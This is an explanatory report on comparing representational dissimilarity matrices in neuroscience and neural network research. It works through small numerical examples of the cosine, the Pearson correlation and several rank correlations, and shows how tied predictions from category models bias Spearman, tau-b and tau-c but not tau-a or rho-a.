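# Comparing representational dissimilarity matrices by rank correlation and by whitened cosine, and why the whitened cosine equals linear CKA

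## What is compared when two dissimilarity matrices are compared?

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a table that lists, for every pair of inputs in a set, how different a system's responses to the two inputs are. The system can be a brain region, a layer of an artificial neural network, or anything else that produces a pattern of activity for each input. Neuroscientists use RDMs to find out whether a computer model organises images or sounds as a brain region does, and RDMs also allow comparisons between two people, species or networks. Each comparison gives a single number measuring how well two RDMs agree.

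Several formulas give such a number, and they can rank the same candidate models differently. Methodologists long recommended rank correlations, which use only the order of the entries. Later work turned to whitened scores, which account for the correlations that noise creates between the entries of an RDM. One of these, the whitened cosine, equals linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score in machine learning, if the distances and the noise meet certain conditions.

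### From activity patterns to a list of distances

Suppose an experimenter shows K images to a system and records P numbers for each. Each image is a condition, and each measured unit is a channel. A channel can be a unit of a network, a neuron, or a voxel, the small block of tissue that serves as a pixel in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan. The recordings form a table with K rows and P columns. Row i, written $\mathbf{b}_i$, is the activity pattern for condition i and can be pictured as a point in a space with P axes. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) calls the arrangement of these K points the representational geometry. The distances between the points determine this arrangement, except for shifts, rotations and mirror images.

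For each entry of the RDM, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, take the squared Euclidean distance. They subtract one pattern from the other, square the P differences, add them up and divide by P:

$$d_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}(b_{ip}-b_{jp})^2$$

The division keeps a large brain region from having larger distances than a small one just because it has more channels. Other common measures, listed in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), include the unsquared Euclidean distance, the Mahalanobis distance (a Euclidean distance taken after a transformation that evens out the noise across channels) and the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns. A table of similarities would carry much the same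 information, but *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) prefers dissimilarities because they behave as distances in a space, where 0 means that two representations are identical, a property that matters later in this report.

For example, two systems with one channel each might be measured under the same four conditions. In system X, the conditions produce the evenly spaced values 0, 1, 2 and 3. In system Y, they produce 0, 0, 1 and 1, so conditions 1 and 2 form one category and conditions 3 and 4 form another. Conditions 1 and 4 differ by 3 in X, so their squared distance is 9, while in Y it is 1.

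Each RDM is a 4 by 4 table, but most of it is redundant. The diagonal holds zeros, because a pattern does not differ from itself, and the lower half repeats the upper. An analyst therefore keeps only the entries above the diagonal and reads them off row by row into a vector. With K conditions the vector has D = K(K−1)/2 numbers. Here that makes six:

| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
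|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X (line) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| System Y (categories) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These two rows are all that any of the scores will use. The number of channels has dropped out.

### Why nobody has to match the units

Comparing the activity patterns of two systems directly, channel by channel, requires deciding which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. For brains, this is not possible at fine scale. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out that different individuals have different numbers of neurons, so a neuron-to-neuron match cannot exist even within a species.

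Kriegeskorte and colleagues faced a harder version of this difficulty when they compared the inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway, of two monkeys and four people who had seen the same 92 images. The monkey data were spike rates from 674 single neurons, recorded with electrodes. The human data were fMRI blood-oxygen signals from 316 voxels per person, and each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons. The 92 by 674 table and the 92 by 316 table have no columns in common, but their rows stand for the same images, so both RDMs are 92 by 92 with the same images along both edges. They computed correlation distances within each species and then correlated the two lists of 4,186 distances, which gave a Pearson correlation of 0.49.

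Distances make this possible because they do not depend on how a system spreads its activity over its channels. Suppose a third system responds to conditions 1 and 2 with the pattern (0, 0) and to conditions 3 and 4 with (0.6, 0.8). Neither channel matches the single channel of Y, but the squared distance between the categories is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as in Y. Reordering the channels, flipping the sign of one or adding a constant to another would not change the distances either. The examples leave out the division by P, which would halve every entry of the new RDM, because a constant factor cancels in all the scores below.

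The psychologists Shepard and Chipman argued in 1970 that relations among representations should mirror relations among things. For example, the internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Laakso and Cottrell applied this idea to artificial networks in 2000 by correlating the dissimilarity structures of hidden units in different networks. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini then gave the method its name and general form in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which proposed RDMs as a common format for comparing brain measurements, behaviour and computational models.

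Two systems with identical RDMs may use their individual units in different ways, and no comparison of the matrices can reveal this. A single score also combines many kinds of agreement. In the study of monkeys and people, the correlation was 0.51 among pairs of animate objects and 0.20 among pairs of inanimate ones. Among the twelve human faces it was −0.05, though this is weak evidence because it rests on only 66 pairs. Within the human brain, the RDM of inferior temporal cortex correlated at 0.38 with that of early visual cortex, which barely separates animate from inanimate objects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues attributed this correlation to similarity of shape, to which both regions respond. The correlations of 0.49 between monkeys and people and 0.38 between the two human regions are therefore similar in size but reflect rather different things that the regions have in common.

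### What a comparator assumes

Schütt and colleagues call the score for two RDMs an RDM comparator. Choosing a comparator means deciding which features of the numbers in an RDM are meaningful. *Comparing RDMs*, in the documentation of the widely used Python package rsatoolbox, orders the options by the strength of their assumptions. The strictest would measure the difference between the two vectors, so a perfect score would require every entry to match exactly. Hardly any model can meet that requirement, because signal strength varies between people and sessions, and network activations are in arbitrary units.

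Giving up the overall size, and nothing else, leads to the cosine. Write $\mathbf{d}_X$ and $\mathbf{d}_Y$ for the two vectors of D entries. Their cosine is

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_X,\mathbf{d}_Y)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_X^{\top}\mathbf{d}_Y}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{d}_X^{\top}\mathbf{d}_X)(\mathbf{d}_Y^{\top}\mathbf{d}_Y)}}$$

The cosine between two RDM vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Multiplying every entry of an RDM by 10 doesn't change it. Using the cosine assumes that dissimilarities are on a ratio scale, like lengths or weights, so that one distance can be twice another and zero means no difference. Since ordinary distances are never negative, their cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if every pair of conditions that one system separates has zero distance in the other.

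Suppose now that the zero cannot be trusted. Noise gives a good reason for this, since two noisy recordings of the same pattern will differ and so produce a distance above zero where the true one is zero. An interval scale is then the safer assumption. Temperature in Celsius is the familiar case: differences between readings mean something, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The matching comparator is the Pearson correlation, which subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries, $\bar d_X$ or $\bar d_Y$, before it takes the cosine:

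$$r(\mathbf{d}_X,\mathbf{d}_Y)=\frac{\sum_k (d_{X,k}-\bar d_X)(d_{Y,k}-\bar d_Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (d_{X,k}-\bar d_X)^2\,\sum_k (d_{Y,k}-\bar d_Y)^2}}$$

Here k runs over the D pairs. Adding the same constant to every entry of an RDM does not change the Pearson correlation, so noise that inflates all distances equally has no effect on it. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore see two consistent procedures for models that predict distances on a ratio scale: the Pearson correlation with ordinary distances, and the cosine with crossvalidated distances. Crossvalidated distances are computed only from products between independent repetitions of the measurement, so noise does not inflate them on average.

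Subtracting the mean discards the zero point of the distances, as a variant of system Y shows. Adding 1 to every entry of Y's vector gives (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1), which we call system Z. Such a system can be built by giving Y one extra channel for each condition, with the value √½ for that condition and 0 for the others, which increases every squared distance by exactly 1. The Pearson correlation between Y and Z is 1, even though conditions 1 and 2 have identical patterns in Y, so that nothing downstream could distinguish them, and different patterns in Z. The cosine is 0.943, so it does reflect the difference. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data from two models of this sort, with the same categories but a different ratio of within-category to between-category distance. Using Pearson correlations, they picked the right model half the time, which is chance level. They did better using the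 cosine with crossvalidated distances, because it kept the zero point, on which the two models differ.

One can assume still less and compare only the order of the entries. Nili and colleagues doubted that even an interval scale was justified for brain data. An fMRI signal may reflect the underlying neural activity nonlinearly, and unless the model also captures that distortion, they saw little reason to expect its distances to be a linear function of the measured ones. A rank correlation measures only whether larger distances in one system go with larger distances in the other, so any transformation that keeps the order leaves it unchanged.

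Switching from squared to unsquared distances is a transformation of this kind. Taking square roots turns the vector of X into (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and leaves that of Y unchanged, since its entries are all 0 or 1. A rank correlation between the two systems does not change, but the cosine rises to 0.894 and the Pearson correlation to 0.632, even though the activity patterns are the same.

### One pair of matrices, two scores

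With the squared distances in place, X and Y score as follows. The products of their entries add up to 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 18, and the squared lengths of the vectors are 116 and 4, so

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_X,\mathbf{d}_Y)=\frac{18}{\sqrt{116\times 4}}=0.836$$

For Pearson one first subtracts the means, 3.33 for X and 0.67 for Y. The products then add up to 4.67 and the squared lengths shrink to 49.33 and 1.33, which gives

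$$r(\mathbf{d}_X,\mathbf{d}_Y)=\frac{4.67}{\sqrt{49.33\times 1.33}}=0.575$$

By the cosine, the line (X) and the pair of categories (Y) are nearly the same representation, but by the Pearson correlation they are only moderately alike. The geometry gives some support to both readings. In both X and Y, conditions 1 and 4 are far apart and conditions 1 and 2 are close together. Conditions 2 and 3, however, are neighbours on the line but fall on opposite sides of the category boundary, where they are as far apart as any pair in Y. This pair adds to the cosine because both distances are above zero, but it subtracts from the Pearson correlation because its distance is below average in X and above average in Y.

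The same two matrices get such different scores because the Pearson correlation subtracts each matrix's mean distance and the cosine does not. This leaves open why the mean distance contributes so much to the cosine, and whether it should. Answering that requires considering how noise affects the entries of an RDM and how those entries depend on one another. For years, most analysts avoided the problem by comparing only the rank order of the distances.

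## Why were rank correlations preferred?

A rank correlation replaces each distance with its position in the sorted list of distances and then compares the positions. In the most common version, Spearman's correlation, the comparison is an ordinary Pearson correlation. Write $R(\mathbf{d})$ for the vector of ranks, with 1 for the smallest distance and D for the largest. Then

$$\rho(\mathbf{d}_X,\mathbf{d}_Y)=r\big(R(\mathbf{d}_X),R(\mathbf{d}_Y)\big)$$

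Equal distances each get the average of the positions they occupy in the sorted list as their rank. The vector of system X, the line, is (1, 4, 9, 1, 4, 1). Its three 1s occupy positions 1 to 3, so each gets rank 2. The two 4s get 4.5 each, and the 9 gets 6. In system Y, the pair of categories, the two 0s get 1.5 each and the four 1s get 4.5 each.

| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
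|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks in X (line) | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Ranks in Y (categories) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Both rows have a mean of 3.5. After subtracting it, the products add up to 9 and the squared lengths are 15 and 12, which gives

$$\rho(\mathbf{d}_X,\mathbf{d}_Y)=\frac{9}{\sqrt{15\times 12}}=0.671$$

Taking square roots of the distances changed the cosine and the Pearson correlation but not the ranks, so Spearman's correlation stays at 0.671. Cubing the distances, or taking logarithms of positive distances, would not change it either. An analyst who uses ranks therefore does not have to justify choosing squared or unsquared distances.

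In their 2014 toolbox, Nili and colleagues recommended rank correlations for comparing RDMs in general. Several arguments of varying strength support this advice, and most assume that the analyst has only a noisy or indirect measurement of the representation. That is usually true for brains, but it is not true when comparing two artificial networks whose activations can be read out exactly.

### Reasons for trusting only the order

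Some models predict only the order of the dissimilarities. A researcher may expect a brain region to place two animals closer together than an animal and a tool, because the animals share a semantic feature, without predicting how much closer. Nili and colleagues also list reaction times and the frequency of confusions as possible sources of an RDM, and there is little reason to think that doubling a reaction time corresponds to doubling or halving a neural distance. Other models make quantitative predictions, and Diedrichsen and colleagues name the activations of artificial networks, perceptual judgements and the statistics of external training data as sources of these. When both RDMs come from networks, both consist of exact numbers. A researcher can still decide that only the order matters, for instance because no theory requires separately trained networks to have proportional distances,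 but that decision depends on the research question and is not forced by the data.

Nili and colleagues' main argument for rank correlations was that an fMRI signal may distort the neural distances nonlinearly. Ranks remove this problem completely when the distortion applies the same increasing function to every distance. But a nonlinear instrument distorts the channel responses from which the distances are computed, and this can change the order of the distances. Suppose the single channel of X saturates, so each step along the line adds half as much signal as the step before. The four conditions now produce 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The squared distance between conditions 1 and 2 is still 1, but the one between conditions 2 and 4 has fallen from 4 to 0.56, so their order is reversed. Spearman's correlation with Y drops from 0.671 to 0.414, while the Pearson correlation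 drops less, from 0.575 to 0.430.

Six distances from an invented channel cannot show how often this happens in practice, but they do show that a nonlinear signal alone does not justify using ranks. Averaging within voxels creates a similar problem, because it gives differences in overall activity more weight in the measured patterns than they have in the neurons. Schütt and colleagues show that, for voxels that weight the underlying features at random, the expected RDM is a weighted sum of two RDMs, one computed from the separate features and one from their summed response. Two pairs of conditions with equal neural distances can then have unequal measured distances, and the order of unequal distances can reverse. Schütt and colleagues account for this by including the averaging in the model's prediction. When two networks are compared, no measuring instrument distorts the distances, although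 the networks' activation functions may saturate in different ways.

Noise is another reason to prefer rank correlations, but only if the analyst takes square roots of the squared distances. Noise that is equally strong and independent for all conditions raises every squared distance by the same amount on average, which affects neither the rank order nor the Pearson correlation. After square roots, however, an offset of 1 in the squared distances turns a true distance of 0 into roughly 1, but a true distance of 3 into only 3.16. The Pearson correlation no longer cancels the offset, while the order stays the same. If noise is stronger for some conditions than for others, it can change the order too, and neither score protects against this. A network that always returns the same activations for a given input has no offset, so a zero in its RDM means that the network does not separate the two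 inputs. A rank correlation discards that information without any benefit.

Finally, ranking limits the influence of extreme distances. In X, the distance between conditions 1 and 4 is 9, so far above the mean that it accounts for 65% of the sum of squared deviations in the Pearson correlation. After ranking, it accounts for 42%. If a recording artefact turned this 9 into 100, the Pearson correlation with Y would fall from 0.575 to 0.339, but Spearman's correlation would stay the same because the distance would still be the largest.

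Rank correlations reduce the influence of extreme RDM entries, which is useful for brain data because the largest measured entries are also the least certain. Diedrichsen and colleagues showed that, under Gaussian noise, the variance of an estimated squared distance increases linearly with the true squared distance. A score that depends heavily on the largest entries therefore depends heavily on noise. An RDM computed from noiseless activations has no such measurement error, but reducing the weight of extreme entries may still be sensible if one odd image would otherwise dominate a comparison of hundreds.

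### What the order keeps and what it loses

Replacing distances with their ranks can preserve much of the geometry. Nonmetric multidimensional scaling, a technique that psychologists developed in the 1960s, uses only the order of the distances between K items. It searches for K points, usually in two or three dimensions, whose distances follow that order as closely as possible. With dozens of items, the solution is often nearly fixed, apart from its overall size, rotation and reflection, because there are far more distances to order than coordinates to adjust. The 92 images from the study of monkeys and people give 4,186 distances, and so almost 8.8 million pairs of distances to compare, while a flat map of 92 points has only 184 coordinates.

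With few conditions, the rank order of the dissimilarities constrains the geometry much less. Three conditions form a triangle, and ranking its sides shows only which is shortest and which is longest. A triangle with sides 10, 11 and 12 is nearly equilateral, while in one with sides 1, 11 and 11.5, two of the conditions almost coincide. If the sides correspond in this order, Spearman's correlation between the two RDMs is exactly 1.

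More conditions help only if the points occupy few dimensions, and activity patterns often occupy many. System Z was built by giving each condition of Y a private channel. Doing the same to X can add 1,000 to every squared distance, so that the entries run from 1,001 to 1,009. The four conditions are then almost equally far from one another, and the line they formed has almost disappeared. Spearman's correlation with the original X is still 1, and it would be for any number of conditions, given enough channels. The order of the distances is therefore compatible with very different geometries unless something else limits the number of dimensions.

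The Pearson correlation misses this change as well. Ranks lose what the Pearson correlation loses and then lose the spacing between distances too.

Ranking reduces the influence of a few extreme values, but it also magnifies small accidental differences between distances that are nearly equal. If a region truly separates all pairs of animals by the same distance, measured values such as 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 differ only through noise. Ranking still assigns them different positions, and when there are hundreds of such pairs, it can spread them over hundreds of ranks. Which effect matters more depends on the distribution of distances, so it is hard to say in advance whether ranking will make a comparison more or less reliable.

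### The cost in statistical power

If a model predicts the sizes of the distances, ignoring those sizes should make it harder to distinguish from other models. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, tested this in simulations based on three fMRI experiments. In the first, the conditions were movements of the five fingers. The simulations compared two models of activity in motor and sensory cortex, one based on the muscle activity behind each movement and the other on how people move their fingers in daily life. The second experiment used the same two models for 31 finger combinations, like chords on a piano. In the third, the conditions were 96 images, and the models were the seven layers of a convolutional network, a type of neural network widely used for images.

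Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte simulated 3,000 data sets for each model at each signal strength. Every data set had eight scanner runs and 160 voxels, with independent Gaussian noise. They compared Spearman's correlation, the Pearson correlation, the cosine and a likelihood criterion, all computed from crossvalidated distances. The likelihood criterion measures how probable the observed distances are under each model, allowing for the fact that distance estimates have unequal variances and are correlated with one another. For each of these scores, they counted how often the model that had generated the data scored better than a rival, which would happen half the time by chance.

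For the five fingers, Spearman's correlation did substantially worse than the other three measures, which performed similarly. Five conditions give only ten distances, and the two models ranked these similarly. The models differed mainly in the sizes of the distances, which ranks discard. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte suspected that the similar rankings had made Spearman's disadvantage larger than usual, though they expected using ranks to reduce power in general.

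The other two experiments supported that expectation less clearly. Spearman's correlation did relatively well compared with the Pearson correlation on both the chords (465 distances) and the images (4,560 distances). Some models predicted a few especially large distances, which made the Pearson correlation, and even more so the cosine, sensitive to noise in those entries. Ranking reduced their influence. In both experiments, the likelihood criterion made the correct decision about 10 percentage points more often than the best of the three simpler scores. Ranking cannot explain that gap, because the Pearson correlation and the cosine also fell short. All three scores treat the entries of an RDM as equally reliable and independent.

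A likelihood-ratio test applied to the activity patterns, the most powerful test possible under the simulated conditions, made the right decision only 1.5 to 3 percentage points more often than the likelihood criterion. So for large experiments, most of the avoidable error came from ignoring how the distance estimates vary together, and the choice between ranks and raw values mattered less.

These simulations could not show the main advantage claimed for rank correlations, which is robustness to nonlinear distortion. The measured patterns were the true patterns plus noise, with no saturation or other distortion, so the expected distances were exactly proportional to the predicted ones. Under those conditions, a method that protects against nonlinear distortion loses power without any benefit. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte thought it might be undesirable to assume a linear relationship for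 fMRI and called the rank approach robust. Diedrichsen and colleagues later wrote that rank correlations can be less powerful but are unaffected by any monotonic transformation of the distances. Their simulations compared versions of the Pearson correlation and the cosine but included no rank correlation, so they give no better estimate of how much power is lost by using ranks.

Whether rank correlation is a good choice depends on the experiment. With five conditions and two quantitative models, ranking discards a lot of information about the sizes of the distances, and the order of only ten distances remains to compare the models. With a hundred conditions, the loss seems to be smaller, at least relative to the Pearson correlation, and a moderate distortion of the distances might well matter more. Even then, the saturating channel is a reason for caution, because rank correlation protects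 only against distortions that preserve the order.

### From general advice to a special case

Spearman's correlation is also quick to compute, which matters when an analysis repeats the comparison thousands of times on resampled data. The likelihood criterion requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every distance, or 4,560 of each for 96 images. Spearman's correlation also makes it easy to estimate the noise ceiling, the score that a perfect model could reach given the noise and the differences between people. Schütt and colleagues obtain its upper bound by ranking each person's distances, averaging the ranks across people and scoring the average against each person's RDM. No other RDM can achieve a higher mean score than this average.

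Recent advice no longer treats rank correlations as the default. The decision tree of Diedrichsen and colleagues first separates models that predict the sizes of the distances from models that predict only their order, and it leads to rank correlations only for the second group. Current guidance for the rsatoolbox package starts from the same distinction. If a model's predictions are on a ratio scale, the guidance recommends a score that uses the ratios, because such a score has more power to separate models. It reserves rank correlations for models that predict, for example, only that distances within a category are smaller than those between categories.

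This guidance concerns comparing models with brain data. When two networks with exact activations are compared, their distances are on a ratio scale by construction, so using ranks needs another justification, such as wanting to ignore any monotonic difference between the two sets of distances.

For models that predict only an order, Schütt and colleagues found that the rank coefficients performed similarly in their simulations. They still recommend rho-a, which differs from Spearman's correlation only in how it treats equal distances. This difference matters because the models that most need a rank correlation are often category models like system Y, which assign the same distance to many pairs.

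## What goes wrong when a model predicts equal dissimilarities?

A category model sorts the conditions into groups and predicts only two distances, a small one within groups and a large one between them. For 92 images in two groups of 46, it gives one value to 2,070 entries of its RDM and another value to the remaining 2,116. Entries with the same value are tied. Measured distances almost never tie, because noise makes them slightly different. Testing a category model therefore usually means comparing predicted distances that have many ties with measured distances that have none.

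Several common rank correlations give the category model an advantage over a model that predicts a different distance for every pair of conditions, merely because the category model's predictions contain ties. This advantage can reverse the result of the comparison.

### A category model and a more detailed rival

Suppose conditions 1, 2 and 3 belong to one category and condition 4 to another. The table below lists the three within-category pairs first, so its columns are in a different order from the earlier tables. The measured distances happen to rank from 1 to 6 in this order.

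| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 23 | 14 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, ranks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Detailed model, ranks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Category model, values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Category model, ranks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both models correctly predict that every within-category distance is smaller than every between-category distance. The category model leaves the other six pairs of entries tied, three among the 0s and three among the 1s. The detailed model puts four of these pairs in the right order. It gets the other two wrong because it ranks the distance between conditions 3 and 4 too low. Most of its additional predictions are right, so it ought to score higher than the category model.

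Spearman's correlation gives the opposite result. After subtracting the mean rank of 3.5, the products of the data and the detailed model add up to 14.5, and both lists have a squared length of 17.5. For the category model, the products add up to 13.5, but the squared length of its own ranks is also only 13.5. The two scores are

$$\rho_{\text{detailed}}=\frac{14.5}{\sqrt{17.5\times 17.5}}=0.829,\qquad \rho_{\text{category}}=\frac{13.5}{\sqrt{17.5\times 13.5}}=0.878$$

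The detailed model gets a lower score even though its numerator is larger. Tied entries share an average rank, which reduces the spread of the ranks and makes the rank vector shorter. Spearman's correlation divides by that length, so a model with many ties has a smaller denominator.

### Kendall's tau in three versions

Kendall's coefficients count pairs of entries instead of multiplying ranks. Two entries are concordant if both RDMs put them in the same order and discordant if the RDMs put them in opposite orders. Let n be the number of entries, which is D for a whole RDM, and let $N=n(n-1)/2$ be the number of pairs of entries. With $N_c$ concordant and $N_d$ discordant pairs, Kendall's tau-a is

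$$\tau_a=\frac{N_c-N_d}{N}$$

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but it still counts in the denominator. Tau-b removes ties from the denominator as well. If $T_x$ pairs are tied in one RDM and $T_y$ in the other,

$$\tau_b=\frac{N_c-N_d}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}}$$

The six entries of the example form 15 pairs. The detailed model has 13 concordant pairs, 2 discordant ones and no ties, so its tau-a and tau-b are both 11/15 = 0.733. The category model has 9 concordant pairs, no discordant ones and 6 ties. Its tau-a is 9/15 = 0.600, but its tau-b is 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.775, which is higher than the detailed model's score. To beat the category model on tau-b, the detailed model would have to correctly order at least five of the six pairs that the category model ties.

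Tau-c makes a larger correction. It divides by roughly the largest value that $N_c-N_d$ could take given how many different values the lists contain. If m is the smaller of the two numbers of different values, then

$$\tau_c=\frac{2m(N_c-N_d)}{n^2(m-1)}$$

The category model has only two distinct values, so m = 2 and its tau-c is exactly 1. It gets this perfect score even though it doesn't predict the order of the distances within each group. The detailed model's tau-c remains 0.733.

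These differences can be easy to miss because it may be unclear which version a software function computes. Nili and colleagues wrote their toolbox for the programming environment Matlab. They noted that Matlab's Kendall function returned tau-b, and they supplied their own function for tau-a.

### Breaking ties at random

Rho-a corrects Spearman's correlation in the way that tau-a corrects tau-b. Schütt and colleagues took it from a 1948 book by the statistician Maurice Kendall and proposed it for comparing RDMs. Rho-a is the mean Spearman correlation over all the ways of breaking the ties. In the category model, the three tied ranks of 2 can be replaced by 1, 2 and 3 in any order, and the three tied ranks of 5 by 4, 5 and 6 in any order. This gives 36 rankings, and rho-a is the mean of their Spearman correlations with the data. If both RDMs have ties, the mean is over every combination of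 orders for the two.

Nobody has to draw the random orders, because the mean has an exact formula. Once the ties are broken, each list contains the whole numbers from 1 to n, whose mean is (n+1)/2 and whose squared length after subtracting the mean is always $(n^3-n)/12$. The denominator of Spearman's correlation is therefore the same for every random order, and only the numerator has to be averaged. Since the two lists are shuffled independently, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The mean rank of a tied entry over all random orders is just the average rank that Spearman's correlation would have assigned to it. With x and y for the two vectors of average ranks,

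$$\rho_a=\frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(x_k-\frac{n+1}{2}\Big)\Big(y_k-\frac{n+1}{2}\Big)=\frac{12\sum_{k} x_k y_k}{n^3-n}-3\,\frac{n+1}{n-1}$$

For the category model, the products $x_k y_k$ add up to 87, and with n = 6 the formula gives 12 × 87/210 − 4.2 = 0.771. For the detailed model, they add up to 88 and the score is 0.829, which equals Spearman's correlation because there are no ties to break. The last term of the formula is misprinted in the 2021 preprint by Schütt and colleagues. With the misprinted term, two identical rankings of six entries would score 1.63 instead of 1.

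| Score | Detailed model | Category model | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.829 | 0.878 | category |
| Kendall tau-b | 0.733 | 0.775 | category |
| Kendall tau-c | 0.733 | 1.000 | category |
| Kendall tau-a | 0.733 | 0.600 | detailed |
| rho-a | 0.829 | 0.771 | detailed |

Tau-a also equals the average score over random orderings of the tied entries. If a tied pair is ordered at random, it is concordant half the time, adding 1 to the numerator, and discordant half the time, subtracting 1. The average contribution is 0, which is what tau-a assigns to a tie. Both tau-a and rho-a therefore give a model with ties the score it would get on average if its tied entries were ordered at random. A more detailed model with the same categories scores higher if it orders those entries better than chance, and lower if it orders them worse.

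To see why this is reasonable, suppose we add a tiny random number to each of the category model's six predictions. This breaks all the ties without adding any information about the data. The model's expected rho-a stays at 0.771 and its expected tau-a at 0.600, but its Spearman correlation drops from 0.878 to an average of 0.771, however small the random numbers are.

### How the true model can lose

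The detailed model in the example contains mistakes, but even a model with the exact true order can lose to a category model if the data are noisy. Suppose the true ranks of the six distances are 1 to 6 and an experimenter measures many people. In every person, the three within-category distances are smaller than the three between-category ones, but noise nearly scrambles the order inside each group. The average ranks across people might be 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2.

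The true model predicts the ranks 1 to 6, and its mean Spearman correlation across these people is 0.817. The category model scores higher, with 0.878 for every person. Its ranks of 2 and 5 are closer to the average ranks than the true model's evenly spaced ranks are, because ranking a noiseless model turns small and large differences into equal steps. Under rho-a, the true model scores higher, with a mean of 0.817 against 0.771. A model's mean rho-a depends on the people only through their average ranks, and it is highest when the model's order matches the order of those averages. So as long as noise leaves the average ranks in the true order, no other model can have a higher mean rho-a than the true one.

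Nili and colleagues showed this kind of reversal in a simulation on a realistic scale. They made a "true" RDM for 92 images by mixing the measured human RDM from the study of monkeys and people with the RDM of a category model. They built 92 activity patterns in 100 dimensions to match it and added realistic Gaussian noise for each of 12 simulated people. The candidate models included the true RDM, several category models, computational models and other brain regions.

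Under tau-a, the true model had the highest mean score, significantly outperformed every other candidate, and was the only one to reach the noise ceiling. Under Spearman's correlation, two category models significantly outperformed the true model, and all three reached the noise ceiling. An analyst who used Spearman's correlation without knowing the true model would have chosen the wrong one with apparent statistical confidence, and could not have detected the error from the noise ceiling because the winning models had reached it.

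This was one simulated data set with a strong category structure built in, so it shows that ties can reverse a comparison but not how often they do. Spearman's correlation also favoured category models in the real recordings from four people, but nobody knows which model is true for those recordings. Based on the simulation, Nili and colleagues recommended tau-a whenever some models predict ties and others make more detailed predictions. They considered Spearman's correlation a good alternative when no model predicts ties.

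Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used tau-a to compare 37 model representations with human and monkey inferior temporal cortex. These included the seven layers of a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled images. The match with the human RDM improved from layer to layer, and layers 6 and 7 came close to the noise ceiling without reaching it. Ties probably had little effect on this ranking of layers, because a layer with continuous activations rarely puts two pairs of images at exactly the same distance.

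### The cost of counting pairs

Tau-a can be slow to compute because it compares pairs of entries. The 92 images already give almost 8.8 million pairs, and doubling the number of conditions multiplies that by about 16. Algorithms based on sorting can avoid going through every pair, but Schütt and colleagues still describe Kendall's coefficients as considerably slower than Spearman's, which is a disadvantage in tests that rely on resampling. Rho-a needs only one sort per RDM and one sum of products.

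Computing the upper bound of the noise ceiling is harder still, because it requires finding the RDM that agrees best, on average, with the RDMs of all the people in the study. Under tau-a, this is equivalent to the Kemeny–Young problem in voting theory, which is to find the ranking of candidates that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. Here the people are the voters and the RDM entries are the candidates. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time when there are many entries.

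The difficulty can arise with just three people and three entries. Suppose one person's distances, from smallest to largest, are in the order a, b, c, another's b, c, a and the third's c, a, b. Two of the three have a below b, two have b below c, and two have c below a, so no single ranking can agree with all three majorities. Averaging the ranks gives every entry a rank of 2, and this fully tied list has a tau-a of 0 with each person. The ranking a, b, c does better, with a tau-a of 1 with the first person and −1/3 with each of the others, for a mean of 0.11.

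Nili and colleagues therefore started from the average ranks and improved them by an iterative search. In their preprint, Schütt and colleagues reported that their toolbox used the average ranks without this search, an approximation they considered reasonable when people's rankings are similar. In the example, where the rankings are not similar, the supposed upper limit would be 0 and a model could exceed it.

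For rho-a, the average ranks are the exact solution. In the example with three people, the ranking a, b, c has a rho-a of 1 with the first person and −0.5 with each of the others, so its mean is 0, no better than the averaged list. Schütt and colleagues prefer rho-a to tau-a because it has this exact solution and is faster to compute. The rsatoolbox documentation now generally recommends rho-a among the rank correlations and keeps tau-a for comparison with earlier results.

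In simulations with 10 people, 40 conditions and two repetitions, Schütt and colleagues found the rank coefficients about equally good at separating models, so they chose rho-a for another reason. The competing models were the layers of a deep network, which produce few ties. Tau-a differs from tau-b, and rho-a from Spearman's correlation, only when there are ties, so the result is weak evidence about category models.

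### Scores that cannot reach 1

Treating ties as guesses lowers the highest score that a model can reach. In the example with four conditions, the category model makes no false prediction about the order of any two entries, and it still scores only 0.771 on rho-a and 0.600 on tau-a. No data without ties could give it a higher score. For a category model with w within-category and b between-category entries, the highest possible scores against such data are

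$$\rho_a^{\max}=\frac{3wb}{n^2-1},\qquad \tau_a^{\max}=\frac{2wb}{n(n-1)}$$

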